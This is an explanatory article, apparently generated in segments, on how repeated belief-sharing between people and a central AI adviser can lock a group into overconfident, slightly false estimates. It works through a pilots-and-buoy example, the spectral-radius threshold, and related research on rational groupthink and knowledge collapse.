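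Having many contacts is harmless in itself. When people split their attention equally among their contacts and all attention is mutual, influence is proportional to the number of contacts. Someone with 500 contacts in a population of a million, where the average is 50, has an influence of one in 100,000. The danger comes from small groups that get some attention from everyone. Suppose the staff of a newsdesk get 5% of everyone else's attention and give 10% of their own to outsiders. Their combined influence is 0.05/(0.05 + 0.10), or one-third, however large the population. Doubling the attention they give outsiders would reduce their influence as much as halving the attention they get. If they gave all their attention to outsiders, their influence would fall to just under 5%, which is still too much for the errors to average out.

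Quick agreement isn't evidence that a group is right. Hana's village nearly agrees after a few rounds. People in a huge ring who listen only to themselves and their two immediate neighbours take extremely long to agree, but their consensus is the plain average of all their estimates.

Large groups can also lose evidence when most people start with no opinion. Golub and Jackson's condition assumes that everyone starts with an estimate. In *Naive Learning with Uninformed Agents* (2016), people without one adopt the views that reach them, so an early opinion can spread through a whole neighbourhood before much averaging takes place. The final consensus may then reflect only a fraction of the signals, even in a network where averaging would otherwise have worked well.

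### The case for simple averaging

To correct for repetition, people must know who heard whom. Suppose a second and a third appraiser have each heard the first one but not each other, and a fourth hears all three. The fourth should add the second and third announcements and then subtract the first, because both already contain it. So the more confident the first appraiser was, the less confident the fourth should be, given what the second and third announced. But if the second and third had never heard the first, subtracting the first opinion would be a new mistake. Gagnon-Bartsch and Rabin (2022) describe this kind of subtraction as typical of rational learning, in which people should imitate only to a limited extent and should often do the opposite of what some predecessors did.

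Averaging requires only the current opinions of the people one listens to. In a group of fixed size, its results are perfect only if the weights happen to meet an exact condition that DeMarzo and colleagues derived. Golub and Jackson showed that in large groups it can come as close to perfect as one likes, across a wide range of networks. Averaging also describes behaviour fairly well, though not exactly. *Wisdom of Crowds Through Myopic Self-Confidence Adaptation* (2025) cites small-group experiments and social media studies in which repeated averaging had predictive power. But in *Influential listeners*, Corazzini, Pavesi and colleagues (2012) found that participants' influence depended on how many others they listened to as well as on how many listened to them. That would make sense if people gave extra weight to those who had heard more.

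The case for naive learning is stronger when evidence keeps arriving. In *Non-Bayesian Social Learning with Heterogeneous and Time-Varying Aggregation Rules*, Oukaci, Rodríguez Farrés and Cerquides (2026) study people who combine their neighbours' latest beliefs in each round and then update on a new private signal. These people learn the truth even if their averaging rules differ and change over time, as long as information can flow between all of them and their combined signals can identify the truth. Talking can't make the group learn faster than its members' evidence allows, and under some rules a single uninformed member can greatly slow everyone's learning.

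The three people in Eyster and Rabin's model also received new evidence forever, yet they could end up certain of something false. This could happen because they added one another's log-odds at full weight, so the total weight of old evidence grew faster than new evidence arrived. Oukaci and colleagues show that the rules they study all amount to averaging log-odds with weights that sum to one. An old signal therefore keeps about the same weight in the group's belief from round to round, and new signals eventually outweigh it.

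## Mutual trust between one AI and many users: the threshold

Qiu and colleagues model a network in which a single, central AI adviser learns from all its users and advises all of them. They don't require trust weights to sum to one, and they calculate how much trust it takes to turn successful learning into permanent error.

Suppose four pilots guide ships through a strait and want to know how fast the current runs at spring tide. Every day, each pilot times a drifting float, which gives the speed with a standard error of 1 knot. They also consult an AI assistant. It gets an equally noisy daily reading from its own buoy, and its developer retrains it every night on what the pilots tell it. The current never changes and nobody stops measuring, so if they pooled all their readings properly, they could get as close to the true speed as they liked.

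### One round of updating

Every agent in the model has two beliefs. The private belief, with precision P, is the plain average of the agent's own readings. Each reading here has a precision of 1, so P is the number of days so far. The total belief, with precision Q, combines the private belief with what others reported the day before. Agents report only their total beliefs, so nobody can tell how much of a report comes from the sender's own readings.

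The pilots don't talk to one another. Each trusts the AI with weight λ2, and the AI trusts each pilot with weight λ1, which stands for how strongly training pulls the AI towards its users' views. The precisions therefore follow two rules:

a pilot's Q today = P + λ2 × (the AI's Q yesterday)

the AI's Q today = P + λ1 × (the sum of the pilots' Qs yesterday)

The estimates are averages of the same inputs, each weighted by its precision. Suppose both trust weights are 0.6. After two days, a pilot called Sanna has readings that average 3.5 knots, and the AI's report from the first day was 4.2 knots with precision 1. Her new estimate is (2 × 3.5 + 0.6 × 4.2)/2.6, or 3.66 knots, with precision 2.6.

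So far she has done nothing unreasonable, and has even discounted the AI's report. On the third day, the AI's report already includes what Sanna told it on the first, but she still treats it as an independent source. The AI makes the same mistake about the pilots. Qiu and colleagues think both mistakes are realistic, because developers train on human feedback as if the model had not influenced it, and users see chatbots as neutral third parties.

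Some evidence about the AI's half comes from Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*. They trained two small language models to judge yes-or-no questions from written reports, then added eight reports that only relayed earlier evidence. Although the prompts labelled these reports as relays, the models' log-odds still moved by about 1.5 bits on average. Extra training that penalized any response to relayed evidence reduced this shift by about 90%. A model can evidently learn to disregard repetition when the reports are labelled, but nobody labels them in the pilots' loop.

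### One reading goes round the loop

Sanna's day 1 reading starts with a weight of 1 in her own belief. The AI receives it on day 2 and gives it a weight of 0.6. On day 3, all four pilots get it from the AI and add it with a weight of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. The reading is new to the other three, but Sanna now counts it 1.36 times.

The AI next receives the reading from four people. Sanna's belief counts it 1.36 times and each of the others' counts it 0.36 times, for a total of 2.44. The AI now gives the reading a weight of 0.6 × 2.44, or 1.46, and its updated belief influences the pilots' beliefs the next day.

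| Day | Weight in Sanna's belief | Weight in each other pilot's belief | Weight in the AI's belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 1.36 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 1.36 | 0.36 | 1.46 |
| 5 | 1.88 | 0.88 | 1.46 |
| 30 | 135 | 134 | 322 |

A trip round the loop takes two days, and each echo is 1.44 times as large as the one before. The echoes grow because four pilots repeat the reading, which more than offsets the discounts applied by the AI and the pilots. The AI multiplies what each pilot reports by 0.6, and each pilot does the same to what the AI reports back, so the growth factor is 4 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 1.44.

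By day 30, Sanna counts her first reading 135 times and that morning's reading once. The new reading will also produce echoes, but they will always be 29 days behind those of the first.

### Adding up the echoes

The general result for any network uses the trust matrix W. Each row contains one listener's trust weights for everyone else. In the pilots' network, the AI's row has a zero for itself and λ1 for each pilot. Each pilot's row has λ2 for the AI and zeros elsewhere.

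Let Q and P now stand for the lists of everybody's precisions, with the day as a subscript. Multiplying a list by W gives what each agent takes from the others, so the updating rule is

Q_t = P_t + W Q_(t−1)

Yesterday's Q was built in the same way from the day before, so we can substitute again and again until only private evidence is left:

Q_t = P_t + W P_(t−1) + W² P_(t−2) + …

The W² term is private evidence that has been passed on twice. Each entry of W² is found by multiplying the trust weights along every two-step route from one agent to another, then adding the products. Higher powers cover longer routes.

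A reading from day u belongs to its owner's private evidence on that day and on every later one. It therefore enters the total beliefs of day t directly, and again through every power of W up to the number of days since. Altogether, the model multiplies the readings of day u by

I + W + W² + … + W^(t−u)

where I is the identity matrix, which stands for each agent's own direct use of a reading. The means follow the same rule. Each agent's estimate is a weighted average of every reading that anyone has taken, and this sum gives the weights. Whether the group learns the truth depends on how the sum behaves as the days pass, and that depends on the spectral radius r(W), the factor by which repeated passing through W eventually multiplies a quantity.

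If r(W) is below 1, the echoes die out and the sum levels off. With trust weights of 0.4 in the pilots' network, Sanna's first reading ends up counting 1.44 times in her own belief and 0.44 times in that of each other pilot. Every later reading she takes eventually counts the same amount, so random errors average out and all the estimates converge on the true speed.

If r(W) is exactly 1, as with weights of 0.5, the echoes stay the same size. A reading's weight rises by about the same amount with each trip round the loop, so older readings count for more. But the total weight is spread over more and more readings, so the first day's share after t days is roughly 2/t, which shrinks towards zero. The pilots' estimates therefore converge to the truth, but the pilots are far too confident in them. By day 100, each pilot claims the precision of 3,800 readings, while the estimate is about as accurate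 as an average of 340.

If r(W) is above 1, the weight of a reading grows exponentially with its age. Moving the same reading one day earlier multiplies its eventual weight by about r(W), however long the pilots continue. The shares of the different days then settle down. Everything measured after the first n days gets, in the end, a share of about

1 / r(W)ⁿ

With weights of 0.6, r(W) is 1.2. Readings after day 10 therefore together get 16% of the final weight, and those after day 30 get 0.4%, even if the pilots keep measuring for centuries. If the current sped up by one knot after day 30, their estimates would eventually rise by about 0.004 knots.

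This is why the belief freezes at a false value. The errors in the first few days' readings keep a fixed share of the total, and later readings never get enough weight to cancel them. Because the errors vary continuously, the probability that they add up to exactly zero is zero. A single noisy reading also has zero probability of being exactly right, so a false final belief doesn't imply a large error. The problem is that the error stops shrinking, and its final size depends on how far trust exceeds the threshold.

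Stated confidence behaves quite differently in the three cases. The table gives a pilot's Q, the number of independent readings that would justify the pilot's confidence.

| Day | Readings everyone has taken | Pilot's Q, weights of 0.4 | Pilot's Q, weights of 0.5 | Pilot's Q, weights of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 26 | 43 | 80 |
| 20 | 100 | 63 | 160 | 765 |
| 30 | 150 | 102 | 353 | 5,195 |

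In the last column, a pilot on day 30 claims to know the speed to within about 0.014 knots, but even a perfect combination of all 150 readings would have a standard error of 0.08 knots.

The same condition applies to loopy belief propagation, an algorithm that estimates unknown quantities by passing messages around a network. *Message Error Analysis of Loopy Belief Propagation for the Sum-Product Algorithm* (2010) sets out a known result for bell-shaped beliefs. If the matrix of link strengths, ignoring their signs, has a spectral radius below 1, the sum of its powers is finite and the algorithm's means converge to the correct values. The variances can still be wrong because they count only some of the routes through the network. Similarly, the pilots with weights below 0.5 reach sound estimates in the long run, but their confidence in those estimates is not guaranteed to be sound.

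### How much trust is too much

For one AI and its users, r(W) takes two lines to find. After many rounds, all the precisions grow by the same factor r in each round. If a is the AI's precision and h is each user's, and N is the number of agents including the AI, then

r × a = (N − 1) × λ1 × h

r × h = λ2 × a

Multiplying the two equations together and cancelling a and h gives r² = (N − 1)λ1λ2, so

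r(W) = √((N − 1)λ1λ2)

Beliefs lock in if (N − 1)λ1λ2 is above 1 and converge to the truth otherwise. Qiu and colleagues' general theorem leaves out the boundary case, but their corollary for one AI and many users includes it.

This quantity, which was 1.44 for the pilots, is the size of each new echo relative to the last. If there are many users, neither side needs to trust the other much to cross the threshold. With 100 users and one AI, equal trust weights just above 0.1 are enough. Everybody would then be treating everybody else's reports as almost ten times less precise than claimed, which most people would call healthy scepticism. With 10,000 users, the critical weight is 0.01.

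These figures assume that the AI's trust in one user doesn't fall as others join. Qiu and colleagues concede in a footnote that people tend to lower their trust as a group grows, and that a poll of 5 million strangers may influence a reader less than a talk with five friends. If the AI has a fixed amount of trust T to divide among its users, then λ1 = T/(N − 1) and the condition becomes Tλ2 > 1, which doesn't depend on the number of users. A large user base is therefore dangerous in this model only if the AI's total trust in its users grows with it.

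Lock-in can occur with any number of agents, so Qiu and colleagues argue that tailoring a model to each user would merely replace one big echo chamber with many small ones. But lock-in requires much more trust in the small ones. If each pilot had a separate AI that learned from nobody else, the condition for lock-in would be λ1λ2 > 1, so at least one side would have to rate the other's reports as better than claimed. With both weights at 0.6, the product would be only 0.36, and every pilot would learn the true speed.

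Better instruments don't move the threshold, because it depends only on the trust weights and the number of agents. A buoy a hundred times as precise would improve the AI's early readings and so reduce the likely error, but the belief would still freeze. The threshold is also the same if the AI has no instrument and only passes on what users believe.

When beliefs freeze, each of the AI's readings influences the result more than a user's reading does. In the pilots' case, one AI reading counts for about as much as two readings from any one pilot. With 100 users and trust just above 0.1, it would count for about as much as ten from any one user. *Naive Bayesian Learning in Social Networks* (2018) has a related finding for a model in which each person gets a single signal at the start. A signal's weight in the consensus is proportional to its precision times its owner's centrality, a measure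 of how much attention the owner gets, directly and through others. Improving the signal of a central but poorly informed agent can make the consensus worse, because the signal gains weight while it is still unreliable.

### The simulated runs

Qiu and colleagues checked the threshold by simulating the equations 15 times each with (N − 1)λ1λ2 set to 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1. At 0.9, the runs converged towards the true value. At 1.0, they still tended towards it, but with excessive confidence. At 1.1, every run converged on a false value, which differed between runs.

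The small step from 1.0 to 1.1 changes the process qualitatively. At 1.1, r(W) is about 1.049, so the agents' claimed precision eventually doubles about every 15 rounds. All the rounds after the 63rd together hold only 5% of the final weight. At 1.0, the share held by any finite number of early rounds falls toward zero as more rounds are added.

Overconfidence, by contrast, increases gradually. In the pilots' network at 0.9, a pilot's claimed precision would grow by almost 15 readings a day in the long run, although the whole group takes only five. People's confidence can therefore be badly inflated well before they reach the threshold, even if their beliefs converge on the truth.

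These runs test the algebra, and their results match it. They include no people or language models, so they can't show which side of the threshold real users are on. Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence on that question separately, in simulations with language models and in records of real chats.

### Which belief freezes, and whose

The theorem as printed has two mistakes that change what the general result means but don't affect the threshold for one AI and many users.

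The first is a matter of notation. The theorem is about whether an agent's mean converges to the truth, but it uses the symbol for the private mean, which is the average of the agent's own readings. That average converges to the truth whatever the levels of trust, because random errors average out. The proof is about the mean of the total belief, and the theorem is correct only if the symbol means that instead.

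So everyone in a locked-in group has evidence against the shared belief. If Sanna kept a logbook and averaged only her own readings, the average would get ever closer to the true speed. She ignores that average because she counts the AI's report as thousands of readings' worth of evidence and her logbook as only a few dozen.

The other slip is in the theorem's claim about who fails to learn the truth. According to the theorem, at least one agent fails if r(W) is above 1, and every agent fails if W is also invertible. The second part is false. A counterexample is two pairs of pilots who work on different coasts, with no contact between the pairs. In the first pair, each pilot trusts the other with weight 2, and in the second pair the weight is 0.5. The matrix for all four pilots is invertible and has a spectral radius of 2, but only the first pair locks in. The second pair's own matrix has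 a spectral radius of 0.5, so those two pilots still learn the truth.

Agents lock in if they belong to a loop that amplifies, or if they listen to someone in such a loop, directly or through others. With one AI and many users, everyone belongs to the same loop, so they all lock in together. The invertibility condition wouldn't cover this case, because the users all have identical rows in W, which makes the matrix non-invertible once there are two of them.

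It also matters who listens to whom. Suppose a harbour surveyor reports her readings to the AI every day but never consults it. Her belief contains no echoes, so she learns the true speed, but she can't correct the pilots' beliefs. Her precision grows by one reading a day, while the AI's grows by about 20% a day. The AI soon treats her as a poorly informed source among several very confident ones and gives her correct reports almost no weight in its average.

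### When trust is unequal or changes

Real users don't all trust an AI equally, and their trust doesn't stay constant. Qiu and colleagues extend the result to cover this. Let λ1,k be the AI's trust in agent k, and λk,1 that agent's trust in the AI. Lock-in follows if the sum

λ1,2 λ2,1 + λ1,3 λ3,1 + … + λ1,N λN,1

always stays above some constant greater than 1. The weights must also remain within fixed positive limits and change only slightly from one round to the next. The proof shows that some small enough rate of change will do, without saying what it is.

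Because the sum pairs the two kinds of trust user by user, their averages alone don't determine the outcome. With 100 users and an average weight of 0.1 in both directions, equal trust makes the sum exactly 1, and the group just manages to learn the truth. Now suppose half the users trust the AI at 0.18 and the other half at 0.02, and the AI's trust in its users is divided in the same way.

| Whom the AI trusts more | Sum of the products | Outcome |
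|---|---|---|
| users who trust it more | 50 × 0.18² + 50 × 0.02² = 1.64 | lock-in |
| users who trust it less | 100 × 0.18 × 0.02 = 0.36 | everyone learns the truth |

The top row seems closer to how chatbots work. People who trust a chatbot probably use it more, so they supply more of the training data if its developer trains on conversations. A developer who gave extra weight to the views of people who rarely use the product would move towards the bottom row.

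Individual caution doesn't protect the sceptics in the top row. They discount the AI's reports nine times as heavily as the enthusiasts do, but the AI's claimed precision eventually grows by 28% a round, so it increases ninefold in about nine rounds. The sceptics are then as overwhelmed as the enthusiasts were about nine rounds earlier. On their own, sceptics can escape only by ignoring the AI completely. Even if they all did, the sum would fall only from 1.64 to 1.62, so the enthusiasts would stay locked in unless they trusted the AI less or it trusted them less.

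The published proof of this extension relies on a general theorem about changing trust, which requires "primitive" matrices, meaning that after some number of steps, information from every agent has reached every agent. The network of one AI and its users isn't primitive, because a user's report can be only with users after an even number of steps and only with the AI after an odd number. The conclusion still holds. Over any two rounds, the loop multiplies the AI's precision by at least the sum of the products, using the AI's weights from one round and the users' weights from the round before. If trust changes slowly, this sum is still more than 1.

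Because of this back-and-forth, a pilot's estimate eventually alternates between two false values that are close together, one on odd days and one on even days, rather than settling on exactly one. If the AI gave even a little weight to its own previous output, the two values would merge.

The extension covers trust that stays above the threshold. If trust falls below it and stays there, the lock-in reverses fairly quickly. Suppose that after day 30 the pilots and the AI all cut their trust weights from 0.6 to 0.4. At that point, each pilot is claiming more than 5,000 readings' worth of precision, nearly all of it from echoes. But the echoes now shrink by a fifth every day, and after another 30 days they make up only about 3% of a pilot's belief. Beliefs can recover because agents in this model never carry their total belief forward. Each day they rebuild it from the latest reports and their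 own readings, which they keep separate.

Qiu and colleagues define lock-in as the irreversible entrenchment of a belief. In their equations, new observations cannot reverse it, but a fall in trust can. People who remember only their conclusions, and not the observations behind them, would have no record to go back to.

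## How wrong the frozen belief is, and what the result assumes

A belief can freeze very close to the truth. The remaining error follows from the weights already derived. Above the threshold, each day's readings count for about 1/r(W) times as much as the previous day's. Qiu and colleagues prove that some error always remains, but they don't calculate its size. The figures below come from working through their paper's recursion and don't appear in the paper itself.

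The published proof's formula for the weights makes them shrink far too quickly. It divides the evidence from round k by r(W) raised to the power 1 + 2 + … + k, when the power should be just k. With r(W) = 1.05, the formula gives evidence from round 30 less than a hundred-millionth of the weight of evidence from the first round, while the correct power gives it about a quarter. The slip doesn't affect the conclusion that the error persists, but using the formula to estimate the error would give too large a figure.

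### The size of the error

Suppose 100 pilots now use the assistant, so N = 101, and the AI still reads its own buoy. Trust is equal in both directions, so r(W) is ten times the trust weight λ and the threshold is at λ = 0.1. Every reading has a standard error of 1 knot.

The standard error of a weighted average is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, divided by the sum of the weights. On a single day, the AI's reading has a weight of 10 and each of the 100 pilots' readings has a weight of 1. The weights sum to 110 and their squares sum to 200, so the error is √200/110, or 0.129 knots. A plain average of the 101 readings would have a slightly smaller error of 0.100 knots.

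Across days, the weights run 1, 1/r, 1/r² and so on. Applying the same rule to them gives a second factor, and the typical final error is roughly

0.129 × √((r − 1)/(r + 1))

This comes to 0.020 knots at λ = 0.105, where r is 1.05, and 0.074 knots at λ = 0.2, where r is 2.

The formula smooths over the alternation between odd and even days. Adding up the weights exactly gives the following results for the AI's estimate. The pilots' estimates eventually follow it a day behind.

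| Trust weight λ | r(W) | Typical error, odd days | Typical error, even days | Typical gap between the two values | Properly pooled readings that would be as accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.105 | 1.05 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.001 | about 2,480 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.086 | 0.072 | 0.05 | 135 to 194 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 9 to 106 |

Just above the threshold, the pilots lock in on a value about as accurate as 25 days of perfect pooling would have given them. At λ = 0.2, the value is no better than they would have got by pooling less than two days' readings. If everyone takes everyone else's reports at face value, the AI's estimate on odd days depends heavily on the first buoy reading, because the repeated information that carries the most weight on those days started with the AI.

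A hand calculation shows the alternation. Suppose λ is 0.2 and every reading is perfect except the AI's first, which is 1 knot too high. The AI's estimate is too high by 0.106 knots on day 3, 0.033 on day 4, 0.077 on day 5 and 0.029 on day 6. The error settles at 0.067 knots on odd days and 0.028 on even days, however many perfect readings follow.

With mild excess trust, the theorem's "false" value is typically off by about 0.02 knots, which would be good enough for most purposes. But the AI is far too confident in it. At λ = 0.105, the AI reports a standard error of 0.0019 knots by day 100, about a tenth of its typical error. At λ = 0.2, it reports 0.000009 knots by day 30, when its typical error is about 0.07.

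As more people join, lock-in requires less trust, but the frozen value also becomes more accurate because more people contribute to the early readings. With 10,000 pilots and λ = 0.02, r is again 2 and the typical error is only about 0.01 knots or less. If equal trust weights fall faster than one over the square root of the number of users, a growing group eventually drops below the threshold for lock-in. Each person's influence on the AI probably does weaken as the number of users grows. It is less obvious why a user's trust in the AI should weaken too, since most users don't know how many others have shaped the answer.

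### When the AI's own evidence is biased

The result assumes that everyone's readings are right on average. That assumption is generous for an AI, whose independent evidence may be skewed in the same direction every time.

Suppose the buoy always reads 1 knot too high and the trust weight is 0.09. That is safely below the threshold, so every reading eventually counts as much as any other from the same source. The AI gives a pilot's reading 0.09 times the weight of a buoy reading, so the buoy's share of the AI's belief is 1/(1 + 100 × 0.09), or 10%, and the AI ends up 0.1 knots too high. Each pilot also gives some extra weight to their own readings, which reduces the buoy's share of the pilot's belief to 8.3%. The pilots settle 0.083 knots above the truth. More measuring doesn't help, because averaging removes errors that vary from day to day but not a constant error.

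Proper pooling would have given the buoy a weight of 1/101 and left an error of 0.01 knots. The AI's central position makes the error from its bias about eight times as large.

Crossing the threshold hardly changes this. At λ = 0.105, the buoy's share is 9.1%, so the bias adds 0.091 knots, over four times the random error from lock-in. A population with a biased AI below the threshold can easily be further from the truth than one with an unbiased AI above it. The theorem's convergence to the truth requires unbiased measurements as well as moderate trust.

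The threshold does determine, though, whether the pilots recover after a repair. If someone recalibrates the buoy after day 30, the pilots with λ = 0.09 gradually recover, and only about a tenth of the error is left by day 300. With λ = 0.105, the first 30 days keep about 77% of the final weight, so the pilots' estimates stay roughly 0.07 knots too high forever.

### Do people overlook the overlap?

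The whole result depends on users treating the AI as an independent source. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) calls this form of double counting "correlation neglect" and cites several earlier experiments in which people did this.

People also tend to underuse AI advice, which may offset the mistake of double-counting shared evidence. Bennouna (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, separates the two effects by comparing the same workers' performance with different AIs. A worker who overlooks the overlap between their own evidence and the AI's can become less accurate when the AI becomes more capable, because they count the shared evidence twice. On ChatBench, a dataset of people answering questions with a chatbot's help, AI assistance raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, but the workers gave the AI's information only about a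 quarter of the correct weight under Bayes' rule.

If that figure is taken as λ2 = 0.25, it wouldn't rule out lock-in, because with 100 users the AI would only need to trust each of them at more than 0.04. This translation is rough, since the workers made one-off choices and the AI wasn't learning from their answers. The finding is therefore some evidence of how much people trust an AI, but very little evidence of whether they would notice it repeating their own opinions back to them.

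Qiu and colleagues name two other forces that work against lock-in, fact-checking and AI abilities that don't come from people, but leave open how strong they are. In their equations, neither force helps if it just adds more readings. A fact-check has to reduce somebody's trust in the reports or get people to discard what they took from those reports.

### Taking the echo out

A known remedy for double counting, at least in theory, is to subtract whatever came from the recipient before passing on a belief.

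*A normative approach to radicalization in social networks* (Bouttier, Leclercq and colleagues, 2023) compares ways of passing beliefs around a network. In the naive version, people send everything they believe, so two friends keep getting their own opinions back from each other. In belief propagation, each message leaves out what the recipient sent earlier, which gives exactly the right answer on any network without loops. A network of one AI and its users has no loops in this sense, because the users don't talk to one another and Sanna's report can return to her only along the link she sent it on.

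Suppose the original four pilots and the AI all trust each other fully. Before reporting to the AI, Sanna subtracts what it contributed to her belief, so she reports only her own readings. The AI adds up its readings and the pilots' reports, then subtracts Sanna's part before replying to her. On day 30, her belief contains 30 days of her own readings, 29 from the buoy and 28 from each of the other three pilots. That makes 143 readings, each counted once. The other seven of the 150 haven't reached her yet because of the delay. Without the subtraction, she was claiming more than 5,000 readings, even with trust weights of only 0.6.

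The two subtractions aren't equally useful. Suppose the AI leaves out of its reply to each pilot what that pilot told it, but the pilots still report everything they believe. Sanna's reading no longer comes straight back to her, but it still reaches the other three pilots, who report it to the AI, which then passes it to her. The growth factor for a round trip falls from 4λ1λ2 to 3λ1λ2. With both weights at 0.6, that is 1.08, so the pilots' beliefs still lock in. With 100 users, the factor would fall by only 1%.

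Suppose instead that the AI learns only the pilots' own readings, while its replies still include everything. Sanna counts her readings twice, once directly and once through the AI, but the double counting doesn't compound. On day 30 she claims 171 readings when there are 150, and her estimate still converges to the truth. A developer who could make only one of these changes should therefore keep the model's influence out of its training data. This is easy in the strait, since the AI can ask for float timings instead of estimates. It is much harder with opinions about the four-day week, because neither the user nor the developer can tell how much of an opinion came from an earlier chat.

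Mossel, Olsman and Tamuz (2010), in *Efficient Bayesian Learning in Social Networks with Gaussian Estimators*, show that people who know the network can work out the subtraction for themselves. Everyone gets one equally reliable measurement and repeatedly tells their neighbours their current estimate. On a network without loops, everybody reaches the average of all the measurements after as many rounds as there are links between the two people furthest apart. For an AI and its users, this takes two rounds. The AI averages everything it hears in the first, and the users copy its estimate in the second. Complete deference to an AI adviser can therefore be rational, provided the AI counted everyone once and the users don't add their own evidence again.

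The remedy stops being exact when users also talk to one another, because a user's opinion can then return to them by more than one route. In a simulated network of 200 people with about 30 contacts each, Bouttier and colleagues gave everyone a weak hint, typically enough to move a person's belief from 50% to about 55%. Belief propagation left most of them at least 99% sure. An extended version, with an adjustable correction for each link and each person, kept beliefs moderate. It can learn these corrections without knowing the right answers, by reducing the correlation between what people send and what they receive when the messages contain no real information. However, it requires every participant to follow the algorithm.

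### What perfectly rational people achieve

People who reasoned flawlessly might escape the problem without any such scheme, depending on what they could see of one another's beliefs.

*Rational Groupthink* (Harel, Mossel and colleagues, 2014) studies people who get a new private signal in every period, choose from a fixed list of actions and see what everyone else chose. For example, the current might be either strong or weak, and each pilot takes a private float reading every morning, then raises one of two flags to show which seems more likely. The pilots see each other's flags but not each other's readings. They all apply Bayes' rule correctly, including when they infer why the others raised the flags they did.

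The probability that a pilot working alone raises the wrong flag would fall exponentially over time. If n pilots shared their readings, the exponential rate would be n times as high. If they saw only each other's flags, the rate would have a ceiling that doesn't depend on n. For bell-shaped signals, Harel and colleagues prove that a group of any size eventually learns more slowly than four people who share their signals. In a group of 1,000, the flags convey at most 0.4% of the private information.

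The cause is a run of early agreement. Suppose everyone raises the "weak" flag in the first few days, but the current is actually strong. Each pilot then needs unusually clear private evidence to raise the "strong" flag. When nobody does, that is further evidence for "weak", since a pilot with very clear readings would have dissented. Dissenting therefore requires stronger and stronger evidence. If the wrong consensus lasts long enough, every pilot rationally ignores their own readings, even though each pilot's readings have come to point strongly to the right answer.

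This can start almost at once. In another version, Harel and colleagues divide a fixed amount of information per period among more and more people, so that each gets a tiny share. As the group grows, it becomes practically certain that everyone will repeat the first period's majority choice through any given number of periods. In their example, that choice is right at most 84% of the time.

Later work suggests the limit is hard to avoid. *Learning in Repeated Interactions on Networks* (2021) extends it to networks in which people see only their neighbours. *The Social Learning Barrier* (2025) finds that the slowest learner's speed has a ceiling regardless of the group's size, the network's shape or people's strategies.

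Sanna's logbook also contradicted her belief, but the pilots with flags are better off because their private evidence grows faster than the amount they need to dissent. A wrong consensus among them therefore always breaks eventually. Correct reasoning makes the lock-in temporary, but it can't recover evidence that people never communicated. An adviser that sees only which option its users picked, and tells them only which option to pick, puts them in much the same position as the pilots.

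### When people stop gathering evidence

Qiu and colleagues' model assumes that the pilots keep timing their floats forever, however good the AI seems. A busy pilot might well stop, which would matter a lot below the threshold, because the estimate improves only while somebody keeps measuring.

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models this choice in a setting where nobody double-counts information. A good decision needs general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of the particular case, such as this patient's symptoms. People who make the effort to learn gain both at once. They benefit personally from what they learn about the case, while their small contribution to general knowledge mostly helps others. An AI that gives accurate advice about the case removes much of the reason to make the effort, and the contribution to general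 knowledge disappears with it.

General knowledge also goes out of date. Let X be its precision, E the precision that people's efforts add in one period, and D the variance of the changes in the world between periods. Then

1 / (next period's X) = 1 / (X + E) + D

Suppose X is 4, E is 4 and D is 1/8. X is still 4 in the next period, because the effort exactly makes up for what becomes obsolete. If people stop making the effort, X falls to about 2.7 after one period and 2 after two, and keeps falling towards zero.

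Whether knowledge collapses depends on how sharply people cut their effort when the reward for it falls. When the stock of knowledge, X, is small, the amount lost each period is proportional to X², and so is the effort needed to replace it. The reward for effort depends on the chance of getting the general part right, which is proportional to the square root of X. If effort has elasticity ε, meaning that a 1% fall in the reward reduces effort by ε%, people's effort is proportional to X to the power ε/2. When ε is above 4 and X is small enough, this is less than the effort needed. Knowledge then shrinks, which lowers the reward for learning and causes knowledge to shrink further.

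With ε above 4 and a moderately accurate AI, a community can therefore end up in either of two stable states, one with plenty of general knowledge and one with none. The more accurate the AI, the more general knowledge the community must start with to reach the good state. Past a critical accuracy, the good state no longer exists and knowledge collapses from any starting point. With ε below 4 there is no such trap, but more accurate advice still reduces general knowledge. In both cases, under a mild condition on what people know about their own case beforehand, long-run welfare is highest at a limited level of accuracy. *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary by MIT's Stone Center, recommends a temporary moratorium on such AI to rebuild knowledge, followed by a permanent cap on its accuracy. It also reports that forums, repositories and other ways of pooling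 what people learn make collapse less likely and leave everyone better off.

Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model leaves out senior experts whose main work is maintaining and passing on knowledge. Everyone in the model learns for private gain, but these experts' effort doesn't depend on whether an AI could answer their own questions. Robbins compares them to the grandmothers who, according to one theory in anthropology, made long human childhoods possible. Even a few such experts would supply some general knowledge in every period, so general knowledge could no longer stay at zero.

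The mathematics supports this objection. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar prove the same result for AI systems that generate new general knowledge themselves, since any steady supply that doesn't depend on human effort removes the state of total ignorance. In the example above, if everyone else gives up and dedicated experts supply only a tenth of the former effort, X settles at 1.6 instead of zero. The experts therefore prevent a total collapse, but the stock still falls to 40% of its original level.

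Nobody knows whether the critical elasticity of 4 is realistic. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, point out that the model's result depends on this number and that the paper doesn't measure it. They expect the elasticity to vary widely between occupations, since doctors and engineers have licences and reputations to protect. The most direct evidence they cite is that the number of questions on Stack Overflow, a public forum for programmers, fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release. Programmers may have been learning less, or working through the same problems in private chats, where other programmers couldn't read the answers.

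## One AI label shown to everyone: the cascade condition

Unlike the pilots' assistant, many AI systems don't learn from the people they advise. For example, a social media platform could have an AI check each post once and show every reader its verdict alongside earlier readers' opinions. Lu and colleagues added such a label to the 1992 cascade model and found that it can stop a crowd from learning before anyone has given an opinion.

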